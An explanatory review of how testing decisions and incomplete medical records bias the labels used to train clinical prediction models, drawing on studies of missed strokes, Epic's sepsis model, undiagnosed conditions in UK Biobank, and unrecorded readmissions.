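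This comparison uses selective testing to study how doctors decide whom to test. A prediction model trained on hospital A's test results would predict lower risk for patients with feature F. An economist would instead correctly infer from the low rate of positive tests among these patients that the hospital tests too many of them.

Abaluck and colleagues calculated that weighting patients' recorded illnesses correctly would increase the net benefit of scanning by more than 300%, mostly by finding embolisms that doctors currently miss. There are many to find, since the US Surgeon General's office has estimated from autopsies that about half of all cases go undiagnosed. But the calculation relies on a model of how doctors decide whom to scan, not on embolisms found in unscanned patients. The claims data also lacked patients' symptoms at the visit, which a doctor would look at first. Mullainathan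 and Obermeyer say the main difference in their own study is that they do not assume recorded data can reproduce the risk as the doctor sees it, and instead measure under-testing by health outcomes.

### Missed strokes in Florida

Follow-up can also provide the missing labels. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied 1,368,560 emergency visits in Florida in 2016 by adults aged 18 to 80 with any symptom associated with stroke. Patients whose stroke is missed usually deteriorate and soon return to hospital, so the researchers linked each patient's visits across the state to infer which of the original visits were due to a stroke, regardless of the first doctor's diagnosis.

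Doctors missed 28% of the strokes in Black patients and 16% of those in other patients. Black patients with a stroke were 11.5 percentage points less likely to receive the brain scans that the standard protocol requires. Among patients who received adequate scans, the rate of missed strokes did not differ significantly by race. Philip and Ozkaya attribute more than 90% of the gap in missed diagnoses to the difference in testing.

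Chang and colleagues' Boston data could not show whether ill Black patients had gone untested more often than other ill patients. The return visits in Florida indicate that this happened there. Suppose Black patients and other patients have the same 10% risk of stroke, and a developer trains a model with first-visit diagnoses as labels. If doctors miss strokes at the Florida rates, then by the formula for untested-as-negative labelling, the model will predict a risk of 7.2% for Black patients and 8.4% for the others. These predictions would give doctors a reason to keep testing Black patients less.

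Philip and Ozkaya trained their own model on the inferred strokes instead, so a patient could count as positive without a scan at the first visit. They included race as a feature so that the predictions would reflect any average difference in risk between racial groups, including differences due to factors the data did not record. Within the same tenth of predicted risk, the testing rate was 24% lower for Black patients. The researchers estimate that differences in how doctors treated similar patients explain 65% of the racial gap in testing. The rest could have other causes, such as stroke being harder to recognise from the information available about some patients.

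Return visits reveal only some of the missed strokes. A person who recovered at home, died there or went to a hospital in another state would look like someone who never had a stroke. A new stroke shortly after an unrelated visit could look like one the first doctor missed. The second diagnosis usually depends on a scan too. If doctors are also slower to scan Black patients when they come back, some of these patients' strokes are missed both times, and the true share of missed strokes is higher than 28%.

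## What do sepsis models learn when the label depends on a doctor's suspicion?

Missed sepsis is harder to find than a missed heart attack or stroke because no single test confirms sepsis, as Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sepsis in silico*. Researchers therefore label patients with rules that search the records for signs of infection and failing organs. The usual sign of infection is that a doctor gave antibiotics and ordered a culture, a test that tries to grow microbes from blood or another body fluid. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient's record has neither, so the rules label the patient as free of sepsis.

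### Three definitions of sepsis

Most research uses Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition of sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applies it to records by requiring a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. The patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs, must also rise by two or more between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

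SEP-1 is a quality measure that Medicare uses to judge hospitals. Research versions require organ dysfunction and two signs of inflammation, such as a heart rate above 90 or an abnormal temperature. The version in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* also requires a blood culture order, whatever the result. Without that requirement, the label depends less on suspicion of infection, though staff still have to order the blood tests that reveal some kinds of organ dysfunction.

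The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population. It requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. According to *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, its criteria for failing circulation and breathing depend on the treatment given, so it is more likely to count patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and can get into intensive care.

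*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 visits and stays at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals.

| Definition | What the record must show | Labelled as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture, antibiotics, organ dysfunction | 5,832 (2.9%) |
| SEP-1 | Two signs of inflammation, organ dysfunction; a culture order in some versions | 2,366 (1.2%) |
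| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, sustained antibiotics, organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) |

The definitions differ most for patients who went home from the emergency department. Of 135,163 such visits, 374 met Sepsis-3 but only 6 met the CDC definition, presumably because hospitals seldom record sustained antibiotic treatment for patients who have gone home.

### How culture habits change the labels

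Suppose two hospitals, G and H, each have 200 patients with new organ dysfunction. At each hospital, the cause is infection in 100 patients and something else, such as heart failure, in the other 100. Doctors at both hospitals give antibiotics to 90 of the infected patients and 40 of the others. Hospital G takes a culture from everyone who gets antibiotics. Hospital H takes one from 60 of those 90 infected patients and 10 of those 40 others.

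Sepsis-3 labels 130 patients as having sepsis at G and 70 at H, although each hospital has 100 true cases. A model trained at G would give these patients an average risk of 65%, and one trained at H would give them 35%, when the true figure is 50% at both. G's labels include 40 patients without sepsis and miss 10 who have it, while H's include 10 without it and miss 40. The formula for untested-as-negative labelling does not cover this case, because it assumes that no patient without sepsis gets a positive label.

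Real hospitals vary at least this much in how often they order cultures. *Implementation of a diagnostic stewardship intervention to improve blood-culture utilization* reports that when two surgical intensive care units tried to cut unnecessary blood cultures, the rate fell from 193 to 56 per 1,000 patient-days in one unit and from 191 to 77 in the other. The number of sepsis labels would fall by less if the definition also accepted cultures of other fluids.

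Payment rules and supply shortages also affect how often doctors order blood cultures. The SEP-1 measure requires cultures for all patients who meet its criteria, and a hospital's payments depend partly on compliance. *Overcultured?* (2023) found that after the measure began in 2015, emergency doctors ordered blood cultures more often for patients they then sent home. During a shortage of culture bottles in 2024, hospitals restricted testing. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* links these restrictions to a fall in detected bloodstream infections and a change in the mix of microbes found.

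A hospital can take fewer blood cultures without missing more sepsis. In *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) reviewed patients at two hospitals who went without cultures during the shortage, and concluded that most had avoided the test safely. When a hospital cuts back on cultures, some of the sepsis labels that disappear are probably wrong, like G's 40.

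The way doctors order blood cultures can also exaggerate the importance of a symptom. In *The Diagnostic Utility of Fever in Patients With Suspected Sepsis*, about a third of patients with a fever had a blood culture ordered, compared with 10% of patients without a fever. If the same rates applied to patients who truly had sepsis, a label that requires a blood culture would more than triple the apparent effect of fever on risk. The real distortion is presumably smaller, since doctors order cultures for most patients who look septic.

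### Predictions made before doctors act

Doctors' suspicion can enter a model's inputs as well as its labels. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, sells a sepsis model that recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

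*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. In 3,766 of them, the patient met either the CDC definition of sepsis or a version of SEP-1. The researchers gave each stay the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off time, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. For the earliest cut-off, they discarded every prediction made after an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

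| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row has no practical value because it counts high scores in patients who already had sepsis in the model's favor. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that counts every prediction up to that point therefore includes many made after doctors had begun to respond.

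Kamran and colleagues also tested each order separately as a cutoff. Counting only predictions made before the blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. Using the fluid order as the cutoff lowered it only to 0.61, but fewer than a third of patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, so this cutoff removed few predictions.

Reliance on doctors' actions doesn't explain the whole decline. A simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, also declined, with its AUROC falling from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier predictions are harder, and less data is available for them. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The AUROC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and 0.09 for the comparison model, so reliance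 on doctors' actions may account for the difference of roughly 0.06.

The AUROC of 0.47 is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the evaluation used each stay's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so their scores had far longer to peak.

### Why a later study found almost no decline

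Dutta and colleagues repeated this test on version 2 of Epic's model. This version combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. They had trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 earlier visits and stays. Doctors did not see its scores during the study, so the scores could not influence them. The AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the CDC definition.

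Discarding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other two definitions. Discarding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. The results for cultures and antibiotics fit that conclusion, but the lactate result does not.

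The results for cultures and antibiotics follow largely from how the study timed the start of sepsis. For Sepsis-3, sepsis began at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. The main analysis already excluded predictions made after that point, so a cut-off at the same orders could remove almost nothing from the patients with sepsis. The CDC definition had a similar starting point. For SEP-1, sepsis began when the patient had signs of both inflammation and organ dysfunction, which can happen after a culture order. The AUROC fell only for this definition. In Kamran and colleagues' study, sepsis began only when the patient met the full criteria, often after the orders.

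Lactate was not part of the starting point for Sepsis-3, so that cut-off was a real test, but it may also have changed which patients were compared. While the AUROC fell, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The AUPRC summarises how many of the flagged patients have sepsis across all alert thresholds, and it tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients assessed. If the cut-off left mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point, they would be a sicker and more uniform group, and harder to rank.

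Wong and colleagues' results support this reading. They also tested version 2 against Sepsis-3, but set the cut-off by moving the start of sepsis back to the first relevant order. Using lactate orders lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02 at any of their four health systems. Using the earliest order for lactate, antibiotics or a culture lowered it by 0.01 to 0.03.

The model also matters. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients with the same labels. Version 2 did better everywhere, and only version 2 stayed reasonably accurate on predictions made before doctors acted. This is better evidence of an improvement than comparing Kamran's study with Dutta's, because those studies differ in their patients, definitions and timing as well as in the model.

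Patient mix explains much of the gap in overall accuracy. Kamran and colleagues included only admitted patients. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68.1% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis, which made them easy to rank below the rest. With the same model and definition, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

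### Four health systems with the same model

Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 visits and stays between 2023 and 2025. All four health systems had adjusted version 2 to their own past patients before using it.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before doctors acted | Sepsis rate | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Median stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.9 days |
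| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 7.1% | 44.2% | 1.25 days |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.2 days |

The researchers' main explanation is patient mix. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and more of the sepsis develops after admission. Other research has found that kind of sepsis harder to predict. Emory and MetroHealth saw more patients who arrived with sepsis, along with many who stayed only a few hours. The sites also needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37.

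The timing of blood tests also affected which patients were included in the analysis. Epic advises against using version 2 in the first hour unless the patient has a blood count result, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but 9.8% at Emory. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, and the patients who become septic fastest are not typical of sepsis patients.

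Differences in labels could also contribute. Wong and colleagues do not compare how readily the four systems order cultures, so they cannot separate the effect of labels from that of patient mix. With only four sites, several explanations would fit the ranking.

### When the alert arrives

A model can rank patients well even if its alerts come too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, which had 145,885 visits in 2023. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis under Sepsis-3, 2,253 had an alert at some point. The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of these alerts came after sepsis had begun.

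Sepsis began within six hours after the alert in only 550 cases, or 10% of the total. The published sensitivity for this window is higher, at 14.7%, because the calculation counts 1,703 patients whose alerts came at other times as not having sepsis.

Version 2 gives more warning. In Wong and colleagues' study, the median time from a correct alert to Sepsis-3 onset ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. But Sepsis-3 onset may be a late target. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians written descriptions based on eight real cases in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Doctors may act later in practice, because deciding in a busy ward is harder than deciding on paper. Even so,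 an alert two hours before onset could come after the doctor has decided to start antibiotics.

The choice between counting patients and counting predictions can change a model's apparent accuracy more than any difference between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the standard version 2 model, without local training, both ways on the same 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston.

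The usual per-patient evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. It gave an AUROC of 0.86. The per-prediction evaluation compared each patient's highest recent score, taken every hour, with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Accuracy, calculated separately for each hour after admission and then averaged, was 0.62. At the alert threshold Epic recommended, there were 6 false alerts for every true one in the per-patient evaluation and 24 in the per-prediction evaluation.

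Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-patient method depends on knowing when sepsis began, which no doctor knows in advance. It covers only the eight hours before sepsis, so it leaves out false alarms earlier in the same patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients at Michigan, where the same kind of scoring probably had the opposite effect.

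Other evaluations that score each prediction show smaller declines. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for Sepsis-3 within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve. Local training may explain some of the difference. Averaging hour by hour may explain more, because it compares patients only with others who have been in hospital equally long, so a model can't score higher just because sepsis is most common soon after arrival.

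### Patients whom nobody suspected

Discarding predictions made after doctors' orders removes the help a model gets from those orders, but the same patients still have positive labels. A model could easily pass Kamran and colleagues' test by predicting, ten hours ahead, which patients doctors will culture and treat, but it would still have learned the hospital's testing policy along with the disease. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels leave out patients with sepsis who were never treated.

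These labels also make any comparison between doctors and a model unfair. Every patient with a Sepsis-3 label had a culture and antibiotics, so doctors detect 100% of cases by definition. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis doctors never treat, the warning counts as a false alarm. Some of the many false alarms in these studies may therefore be correct warnings, but the data don't show how many.

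When doctors can see the alerts, the opposite error is possible, because an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Ostermayer and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both studied live alerts and mention this risk. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to past levels after the switch to version 2, and all four systems had already used alerts from version 1. This makes a large increase in labels unlikely, but the alerts could still have changed which patients received the label. The models in Dutta's and Tuttle's studies ran silently, so their results do not have this problem.

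Doctors can instead assign labels by reading the full record. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe a project in which a committee of 18 specialists did this for 375 emergency visits. Reviewers can recognise untreated sepsis if staff recorded enough signs of it, but the work is slow.

Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, used doctors' reviews of 7,663 patients to help label more than a million emergency visits. Their model, from Vital Software, predicts sepsis from the triage nurse's notes, vital signs and basic facts about the patient. It flagged 97.5% of the sepsis cases in which staff ordered a blood culture or a set of sepsis tests within 30 minutes of triage, but only 76% of the cases in which they did not. The model may have detected the nurse's suspicion in the wording of the notes, or the second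 group may have looked less ill on arrival. Staff probably came to suspect sepsis in most of the second group later in their stay. The model could be even less accurate for patients in whom staff never suspected it.

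## How many cases do medical records miss, and in which patients?

To count the people whose illness doctors never suspected, researchers need test results that did not depend on suspicion. UK Biobank tested blood from every volunteer who joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not the person seemed ill. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before they joined.

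### Abnormal blood tests without a diagnosis

The researchers looked for signs of three conditions. For diabetes, they used an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol or more. For chronic kidney disease, they used two different markers to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and required both estimates to be below 60. For anaemia, they used haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. A condition counted as recorded if the person reported it on joining or if earlier records contained a diagnosis. For diabetes and anaemia, a relevant prescription was also enough.

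| Condition | People with a result in the disease range | No record on joining | Share of these with a record five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

Some patients had no recorded diagnosis even though they had been tested. In England and Wales, general practices later ran the relevant test on 85% to 97% of the people without a recorded diagnosis, depending on the condition. Within a year of the first abnormal result, 81% of people in the diabetes range had a recorded diagnosis, but only 37% of those in the kidney disease range and 38% of those in the anaemia range did. Among people who still had none after a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, 36% of those in the kidney disease range and 24% of those in the anaemia range got one within a year.

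A case can be missing from the data because nobody orders the test or because nobody enters the diagnosis. Either way, a developer who treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy will underestimate the risk.

Doctors recorded anaemia less often when it was mild. Of the people whose haemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold for anaemia, 23% had a recorded diagnosis within five years, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it. Doctors may have had good reasons not to record a diagnosis for borderline results, but nearly half of the most anaemic people had no record either.

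A single abnormal blood test also does not establish a diagnosis. UK Biobank tested some participants again in 2012 and 2013. Among those with an abnormal first result and still no recorded diagnosis, only 26% of 452 people were still in the anaemia range, 43% of 23 were still in the diabetes range, and 70% of 61 were still in the kidney disease range. These people are not typical, because those whose results stayed abnormal were presumably more likely to have been diagnosed in the meantime. Still, the 62% figure for anaemia probably includes many people whose haemoglobin was low only briefly. Stricter thresholds give lower figures, at 50% for haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, 13% for an HbA1c of at least 53, and 13% for a kidney filtration rate below 45.

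UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues cite an audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met laboratory criteria for moderate to severe kidney disease had no diagnosis code, close to their own 32%. In a study of five other countries, the corresponding share ranged from 62% to 96% for people with moderate disease.

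### Who gets a record

A model trained on diagnoses can still rank patients correctly if every ill person is equally likely to have a recorded diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues could check this assumption because they had blood results for people with and without a recorded diagnosis. Among people whose blood results were in the disease range, they tried to predict who had a recorded diagnosis using age, sex, recent prescriptions, visits to the doctor and similar information.

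For diabetes, 20% of people in the tenth with the lowest predicted chance of having a record had one, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. The AUROC for predicting a record was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia. The chance of getting a record therefore varies greatly with the features that developers use.

Some of this pattern arises because a diagnosis leads to more care. Among people in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had an HbA1c test in the year before joining already had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of those without a recent test. Many of those with a recent test were probably having routine checks for diabetes that their doctors already knew about. But a model can't distinguish tests that led to a diagnosis from tests that followed one, so it may learn to recognise people under treatment for diabetes instead of the people it is meant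 to find, who have the disease and don't know it.

### Training on records and training on blood tests

Jeong and colleagues measured how much harm this does. They built models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Each model used the same 627 features from before the person joined, and none used the blood results as a feature. The main method was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

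The researchers trained one model to predict who had a record of the disease. They trained another, using only people without a record, to predict who had a blood result in the disease range. They then applied both models to other people without a record and counted how many of the 10% with the highest scores under each model had a result in the disease range.

| Condition | Cases per 1,000 people picked at random | Per 1,000 picked by the model trained on records | Per 1,000 picked by the model trained on blood results | Shortfall |
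|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% |
| Anaemia | 30 | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% |

Models trained on records therefore did much better than chance, but found about a quarter fewer cases than they could have. For anaemia below the stricter threshold of 11 g/dL, they found 48% fewer.

The labels do not account for the whole shortfall, because the two models were also trained on different groups of people. The model trained on records used data from everyone, including patients already under treatment. Comparing it with a third model gives a fairer test of the labels. The third model was also trained on everyone, but with a person labelled positive if either the record or the blood result indicated disease. The model trained on records found 20% fewer cases of diabetes than this third model, 8% fewer of kidney disease and 15%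 fewer of anaemia.

The shortfall also depends on the choice of method. With logistic regression, it was 22% for diabetes, 21% for anaemia and zero for kidney disease. Jeong and colleagues think about 500 cases were too few for the regression to learn from so many features. When they removed the 512 columns that counted past medical codes, the shortfall for kidney disease was 17%.

The diabetes model trained on blood results selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the model trained on records. It found 89% of the unrecorded cases in this group, while the model trained on records found 32%. With both models, about 3% of the non-white people selected had a blood result in the diabetes range, so the extra tests found cases at about the same rate as the others. Among white participants, both models found 18% of the unrecorded cases.

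Unrecorded results in the diabetes range were more common among non-white participants (2.6%) than white ones (0.7%). Part of this difference may come from the test, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

### Why later diagnoses favoured a different model

Few developers have blood results from people whom no doctor chose to test. Without random testing, a common substitute is to wait and see who gets a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues tried this as well, training a model to predict which people without a record would get one within five years. They then scored all their models in two ways. The results for anaemia were:

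| What the model learned to predict | AUROC for low haemoglobin on joining | AUROC for a diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Blood result | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Record or blood result | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Record on joining | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Diagnosis within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The best model for finding people with low haemoglobin was the worst at predicting later diagnoses, and vice versa. A developer who had only the later diagnoses would therefore pick the worst model for choosing whom to test today.

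There are two reasons for the reversal. First, 69% of the people with unrecorded low haemoglobin still had no diagnosis five years later, so the evaluation counted them as healthy. Second, the published figures imply that about 85% of the people who got a first diagnosis within five years had normal haemoglobin when they joined. Most of them presumably became anaemic later. The model trained on later diagnoses was therefore learning to predict future anaemia, not just doctors' habits. This is a reasonable aim, but it is different from detecting low haemoglobin that is already present.

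Waiting for diagnoses worked much better for diabetes. The model trained on later diagnoses found 20.8 cases per 1,000 people tested, about the same as the model trained on blood results. Doctors eventually record most diabetes. The disease also tends to develop gradually, so people who will soon have it resemble people who have it now. Of the people diagnosed two to five years after joining, 34% already had an HbA1c just below the diabetes range.

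Some newer models learn from long sequences of diagnoses and predict many diseases at once. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Delphi-2M, which adapts the GPT language model design to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. The researchers trained it on 0.4 million UK Biobank participants and validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. They acknowledge that it picked up biases from its training data. Jeong and colleagues report that these include patterns that reflect only how the data were collected. The validation would not reveal any such patterns that also exist in Danish records.

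### When unequal testing makes a model unequal

Jeong and colleagues' results show that a model can miss more cases in one group than in another. Chang and colleagues worked out when unequal testing should have this effect. They distinguished disparate censorship, in which two groups have different overall testing rates, from undertesting, in which one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Groups can be defined by race, sex or hospital.

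Suppose 50% of patients at hospital J and 20% at hospital K are at high risk, and both hospitals test all their high-risk patients and nobody else. Their testing rates are then 50% and 20%, which is disparate censorship, but neither hospital undertests. If J instead tested only 40% of its high-risk patients, both hospitals would have a testing rate of 20%. The disparate censorship would disappear, but J would be undertesting. Comparing overall testing rates can therefore suggest undertesting where there is none or miss it where it exists.

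Disparate censorship means that two groups, 0 and 1, are tested at different rates (P₀(T = 1) ≠ P₁(T = 1)). Group 1 is undertested if, over some range of risk r, its patients are less likely to be tested than group 0 patients with the same risk (P₁(T = 1 | r) < P₀(T = 1 | r)). Each group can therefore be undertested relative to the other, at different levels of risk.

Chang and colleagues then considered three settings to find out when a model that counts untested patients as negative would rank patients equally well in both groups.

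| What differs between the groups | When the model performs equally well in both |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Always, even if one group is undertested |
| The mix of patients, but not the risk for given features | If doctors miss no cases, or if they set the higher bar for testing in the lower-risk group |
| The risk for given features, but not the mix of patients | If doctors in each group prioritise patients for testing in the order of their true risk |

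In the first setting, a model that has no information about a patient's group cannot treat the groups differently, although it may be equally wrong about both. In the second, the features predict disease the same way in both groups, so the model can learn from the better-tested group if that group has most of the cases. In the third, the model underestimates some risks but still ranks patients correctly by risk.

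These results depend on the strong assumptions that the test is always right and that the features perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones. They also depend on doctors testing everyone above a threshold and a small random share of everyone else. Finally, the features must include all direct causes of the disease, which excludes cases where a doctor notices something missing from the record. Chang and colleagues expect these assumptions to hold only partly in practice. Chang and Wiens later developed an expectation-maximisation method for correcting the labels.

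To simulate the second setting, the researchers trained models on 2,000 invented patients and evaluated them against the patients' true disease status. With no missed cases, the AUROC was 0.99 in the high-risk group and 0.98 in the low-risk group. When doctors severely undertested the high-risk group, the AUROC fell to 0.90 in that group and 0.85 in the low-risk group. It fell further in the low-risk group, even though doctors had missed none of that group's cases, because both groups shared one model.

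The AUROC was 0.97 in the low-risk group and 0.98 in the other group, even when doctors undertested the low-risk group so severely that nearly all its ill patients were labeled negative. The predicted risks could still have been too low.

In the third setting, the AUROC gap between the groups was larger. When the researchers made four of the ten features predict disease very differently in one group, the gap was 0.13 even with no missed cases, and 0.27 when doctors severely undertested that group. Severe undertesting also produced a gap of 0.14 when the features predicted disease in the same way in both groups. In theory, this gap should disappear with enough data, but 2,000 patients were evidently too few.

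The same reasoning applies when a developer pools data from several hospitals. If a referral hospital has sicker patients than its neighbours and a higher threshold for testing, the pooled data will lack many of the cases most useful for training the model. The model could then perform worse at the neighbouring hospitals too, as the simulated model did for the low-risk group.

Chang and colleagues compared testing by race in Boston admissions from MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database. Their data included 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients.

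| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Basic metabolic panel (salts, sugar and kidney function) | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Troponin | 8.7% | 8.6% |

All these differences except the one for troponin were statistically significant, but with so many admissions even a gap of one percentage point is significant. Because the comparison does not adjust for age or the reason for admission, it establishes disparate censorship but not that any group was undertested.

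### Outcomes that another hospital records

A hospital can also miss an outcome because the patient went elsewhere. Many hospitals use models to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. If a patient returns to a different hospital, the first hospital's records look the same as if the patient had stayed well. *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (Yan, 2025) treats these outcomes as missing not at random, because only outcomes that happened can go missing. No column in the data shows that a readmission is missing, whereas the data do show when a patient was not tested.

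Yan estimated how many readmissions the Duke University hospitals in North Carolina failed to record among dialysis patients. The study compared 5,564 hospital stays at Duke with Medicare claims for 53,009 similar stays across the state. Medicare pays for these patients' care wherever they receive it, so its claims should include every readmission. Yan gave more weight to claims for patients who most resembled Duke's in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. The weighted claims implied a true readmission rate of 27.4%. Duke's records showed 25.1%, or 91.6% of the expected rate (95% confidence interval 86.6% to 98.0%).

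The method does not require linking individual patients across databases, but it assumes that the patients are alike after weighting. The Duke data ran from 2015 to 2022 and the claims data from 2014 to 2018, so a change in readmission rates over time could also bias the estimate.

Duke's records captured an estimated 98% of readmissions for men but 84% for women. They captured 80% for white patients and 57% for Hispanic patients, although the Hispanic estimate is based on only 93 stays. Yan reports 93% for Black patients, but the readmission rates in the same table work out to 96%. Either way, the records were more complete for Black patients than for white or Hispanic patients.

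Yan also found that ordinary checks can make a worse model look better. In a simulation, one feature affected only whether the hospital recorded the outcome, as distance from the hospital might. Adding this feature made the predictions wrong by different amounts in the two groups. But measured against the recorded outcomes, the difference in calibration between the groups shrank from 0.37 to 0.002, so the model seemed to have improved. The difference in AUROC between the groups stayed the same, so it didn't reveal the problem either.

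The result was similar for real readmissions at Duke. Adding whether the patient lived in the hospital's county as a predictor reduced the apparent calibration gap between local and other patients from 0.018 to 0.010. But if living nearby affects only where patients go when they fall ill again, as Yan assumes, adding it made the model more biased.

### Do records miss more cases in disadvantaged groups?

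Several American studies suggest that they do, including studies of missed strokes in Florida and of CT scans for lung clots. The UK Biobank results are more mixed. The table gives the share of people with a test result in the disease range who already had a recorded diagnosis when they joined.

| Condition | Least deprived fifth | Most deprived fifth | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 80% | 81% | 82% | 78% |
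| Chronic kidney disease | 66% | 69% | 67% | 79% |
| Anaemia | 34% | 45% | 36% | 57% |

Records of anaemia were more complete for deprived and non-white participants. Participants with no record on joining were also more likely to have one five years later if they were deprived (36% of the most deprived, compared with 25% of the least deprived) or non-white (44%, compared with 30% of white participants).

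More severe anaemia did not explain these differences. The study's definition of anaemia included inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are more common in non-white people. Excluding these disorders only reduced the ethnic difference in later diagnoses from 14 percentage points to 11.

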